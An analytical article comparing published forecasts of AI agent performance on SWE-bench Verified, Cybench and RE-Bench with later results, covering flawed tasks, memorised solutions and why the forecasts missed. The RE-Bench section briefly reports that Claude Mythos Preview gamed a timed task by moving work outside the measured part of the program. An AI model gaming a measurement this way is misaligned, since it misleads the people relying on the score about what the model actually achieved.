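The survey and the statistical forecast made similar errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but the survey was almost exactly right on RE-Bench. Respondents who expected high RE-Bench scores tended to argue that its tasks suited reasoning models and gave fast feedback, which the statistical forecast could not consider because it fitted a curve to past scores.

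### SWE-bench Verified

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would reach 90% around March 2026. They were off by about a month. On 7 April, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, which gave its score as 93.9%, averaged over five runs. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills, but its own staff had been using an early version since 24 February.

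Progress did not follow the forecast curve, though. The record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before late February, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released that month, scored 80.8% and 80.6%. At the end of February, the forecast looked about 8 points too high. Six weeks later, Claude Mythos Preview had raised the record by 13 points and the forecast looked right.

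Flawed problems may explain why scores stalled near 81%. OpenAI's audit found about 82 of them, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests require particular implementation details, and in 26 they check for features that the description doesn't mention. For example, the tests for one problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

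Epoch AI, which estimates a lower share of faulty problems than OpenAI does, doubted that flaws had capped scores near 80%. The flaws OpenAI found do not always prevent a model from passing. Claude Mythos Preview left only about 30 of the 500 problems unsolved, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI found flawed.

An agent can pass a flawed problem by guessing the hidden requirement or by having been trained on the solution. OpenAI found evidence that models had been trained on solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks need a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the release notes of Django, the project concerned.

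OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the official fix or the exact problem text for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

Anthropic found signs of memorisation in Claude Mythos Preview too. On one problem, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then wrote helper functions identical to those in the official fix. To measure the effect, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every answer with the official fix and estimate the probability that it came from memory. Anthropic then removed each problem on which any tested model's answer looked memorised, and rescored all the models on the rest. At a strict setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench versions. Claude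 Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, and its score stayed roughly the same.

This is good evidence that copying explains little of the gain. But a check for copied code and comments would probably miss a model that has memorized only that a parameter exists, as GPT-5.2 had. Claude Mythos Preview also beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 24 points on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which OpenAI found much less contamination, so most of the improvement is probably real. Even so, scores above about 84% seem to depend partly on memorizing or guessing unstated requirements, which makes the accurate date weaker support for the forecasting method than it first appears.

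### Agents with a simple scaffold

The low-elicitation forecast of 54% was much too low. In February 2026, the SWE-bench team tested current models with one simple scaffold and the same prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, and the tenth-placed model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 70.0%, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). GPT-5 mini, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 59.9% on the same leaderboard, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The curve worked out by hand earlier does not reach 76.8% until about February 2027, 15 months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out.

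The comparison is not exact, because an agent with a simple scaffold can now use a lot of computation. By 2026 most leading models reasoned at length before they acted, and nine of the top ten models on the leaderboard ran with reasoning set to high. However, the forecast did include a score from o1, which also reasons by default.

The 50-message cap that Pimpale and colleagues set also matters. Epoch AI uses a simple loop too, but limits only tokens, and its agents rarely reach the limit. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores improved significantly.

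Elaborate scaffolds had also lost most of their advantage. In 2024, the best one nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. In February 2026, the highest score with any set-up was only 4 points above the best score on the simple-scaffold leaderboard. The two forecasts for January had been 33 points apart.

The low-elicitation forecast was that agents would reach 90% in January 2028. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's prompts for this benchmark are similar to those on the simple-scaffold leaderboard. If Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos Preview with a simple scaffold, agents reached that mark 21 months early.

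### Cybench

The high-elicitation forecast was that agents would reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. They probably reached it in February 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November, reported that the model solved an average of 82% of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Less than three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported 93%. This result came ten months before the forecast date and two months before the start of the forecast interval, which left only a 2.5% chance of an earlier date.

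However, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on only 37 of the benchmark's 40 tasks, leaving out the others for technical reasons and lack of time. A score of 93% on 37 tasks is equivalent to solving about 34.4 tasks, while 90% of the full set is 36. To reach 90% overall, the model would have had to succeed in about half of its attempts at the three missing tasks.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran, in each of ten attempts. To reach 90% of the full set, it would have needed to solve only one of the five tasks that Anthropic did not run. Even on a cautious reading, agents passed 90% by the start of the interval.

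Anthropic also found that its software had marked some successful answers as wrong. Correcting such errors can only raise a score, so Claude Opus 4.5's true score in November 2025 may have been closer to 90% than the published 82% suggests. The choice of tasks and repeated runs also affect scores somewhat. In the later system card, the same model scored 79% on the smaller set of 37 tasks.

Most of the gain probably came from better models rather than better scaffolds, because Anthropic's agents had fairly ordinary tools: a code editor, a command line and standard hacking programs.

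The survey respondents also underestimated scores on Cybench, a hacking test. This was partly because many expected developers to withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny, but Anthropic published its high scores.

### RE-Bench

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 1.13. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast that agents would reach 1 in December 2026, about 13 months later. The result is still inside their interval, but the interval spans almost eight years, so this is a weak test of the forecast.

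Gemini 3 Pro's 1.13 is an average over only five of the seven tasks. If it had scored 0 on the other two, its overall average would have been 0.81, which is still above the forecast of 0.73. To average at least 1, it would have needed about 0.68 on each of the missing tasks. The forecast was therefore clearly too low, but it is less certain that an agent had matched the reference solutions across the whole benchmark. Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which were not tested, might have scored higher.

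Pimpale and colleagues assumed a slightly low ceiling (1.67 rather than 1.82), but this had almost no effect on the error, because the S-curve hardly depends on its ceiling while scores are far below it. For example, if a certain rise in Elo takes an agent from 0.35 to 0.50, another rise of the same size takes it to 0.68 with either ceiling.

Later results use different measures. Stanford's AIMS Lab lists results from METR's published test runs in which each attempt at a RE-Bench task counts as a success or a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 62% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. These figures can't be compared with the 1.13, but they show that agents kept improving quickly.

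Anthropic's own research tasks show the same trend. One task is to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Anthropic estimates that an expert needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Claude Opus 4.5 made it about 17 times faster, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster. Anthropic excluded runs in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated by moving work outside the timed part of the program.

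High scores on such tasks do not mean that AI can do a researcher's job. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidier and give quicker feedback than most AI research. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

The main cause was probably that reasoning models sped up progress, as Pimpale and colleagues had feared. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose by about 6 points a year before OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, and has risen by 14 a year since. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 in December 2025. At the old rate, the record would have been about 141 in January 2026 and would not have reached 155 until early 2028.

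Progress may have sped up again in 2026, but the evidence is mixed. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models' rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3 in the period up to Claude Mythos Preview. The company has few benchmarks hard enough to measure that model precisely, and it attributes the gains to advances by its human researchers. Epoch AI's index shows no second acceleration. The highest score in its data up to mid-August is 162.5, which Claude Fable 5 set in June. That is slightly below the trend for August but within the expected range.

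A rough calculation shows how much of the error faster progress can explain. If the best Elo rating had risen twice as fast after o1, by 154 points a year instead of 77, it would have reached about 1495 in January 2026 instead of 1400. The table applies the 1495 rating to S-curves derived from the published forecasts.

| Forecast for January 2026 | Published | With Elo rising twice as fast | Result |
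|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, low elicitation | 54% | 80% | 76.8% |
| RE-Bench, low elicitation | 0.73 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Cybench, high elicitation | 66% | 94% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | 87% | 98% | 80.9% |

Doubling the assumed pace of model progress almost removes the error in both low-elicitation forecasts. But it moves the Cybench forecast from 16 points too low to 12 points too high, and makes the high-elicitation forecast for SWE-benchVerified, which was already too high, much worse. Faster model progress therefore can't fully explain the errors, and the S-curves for the high-elicitation forecasts must also have been wrong.

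Those S-curves were probably too steep. In the 2024 data, stronger models often came with better scaffolds, so some of the improvement that the curves tied to higher Elo came from the scaffolds. When scaffolds stopped adding much, scores rose less than the curves implied. Flawed problems probably also held down scores on SWE-bench Verified. The published forecast of 87% came fairly close because it underestimated progress in models but overestimated the gains from scaffolds, and these errors partly cancelled out.

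It is less clear whether Elo ratings rose twice as fast, because Epoch AI's index is based on benchmark scores rather than votes. Training on agent tasks may instead have improved agents without raising their Elo much, as Apollo Research's summary had suggested it could. In that case, the straight line from release dates to Elo could have been roughly right, and the error would be in the S-curves. Either a faster rise in Elo or this effect of training would lead to higher benchmark scores than forecast.
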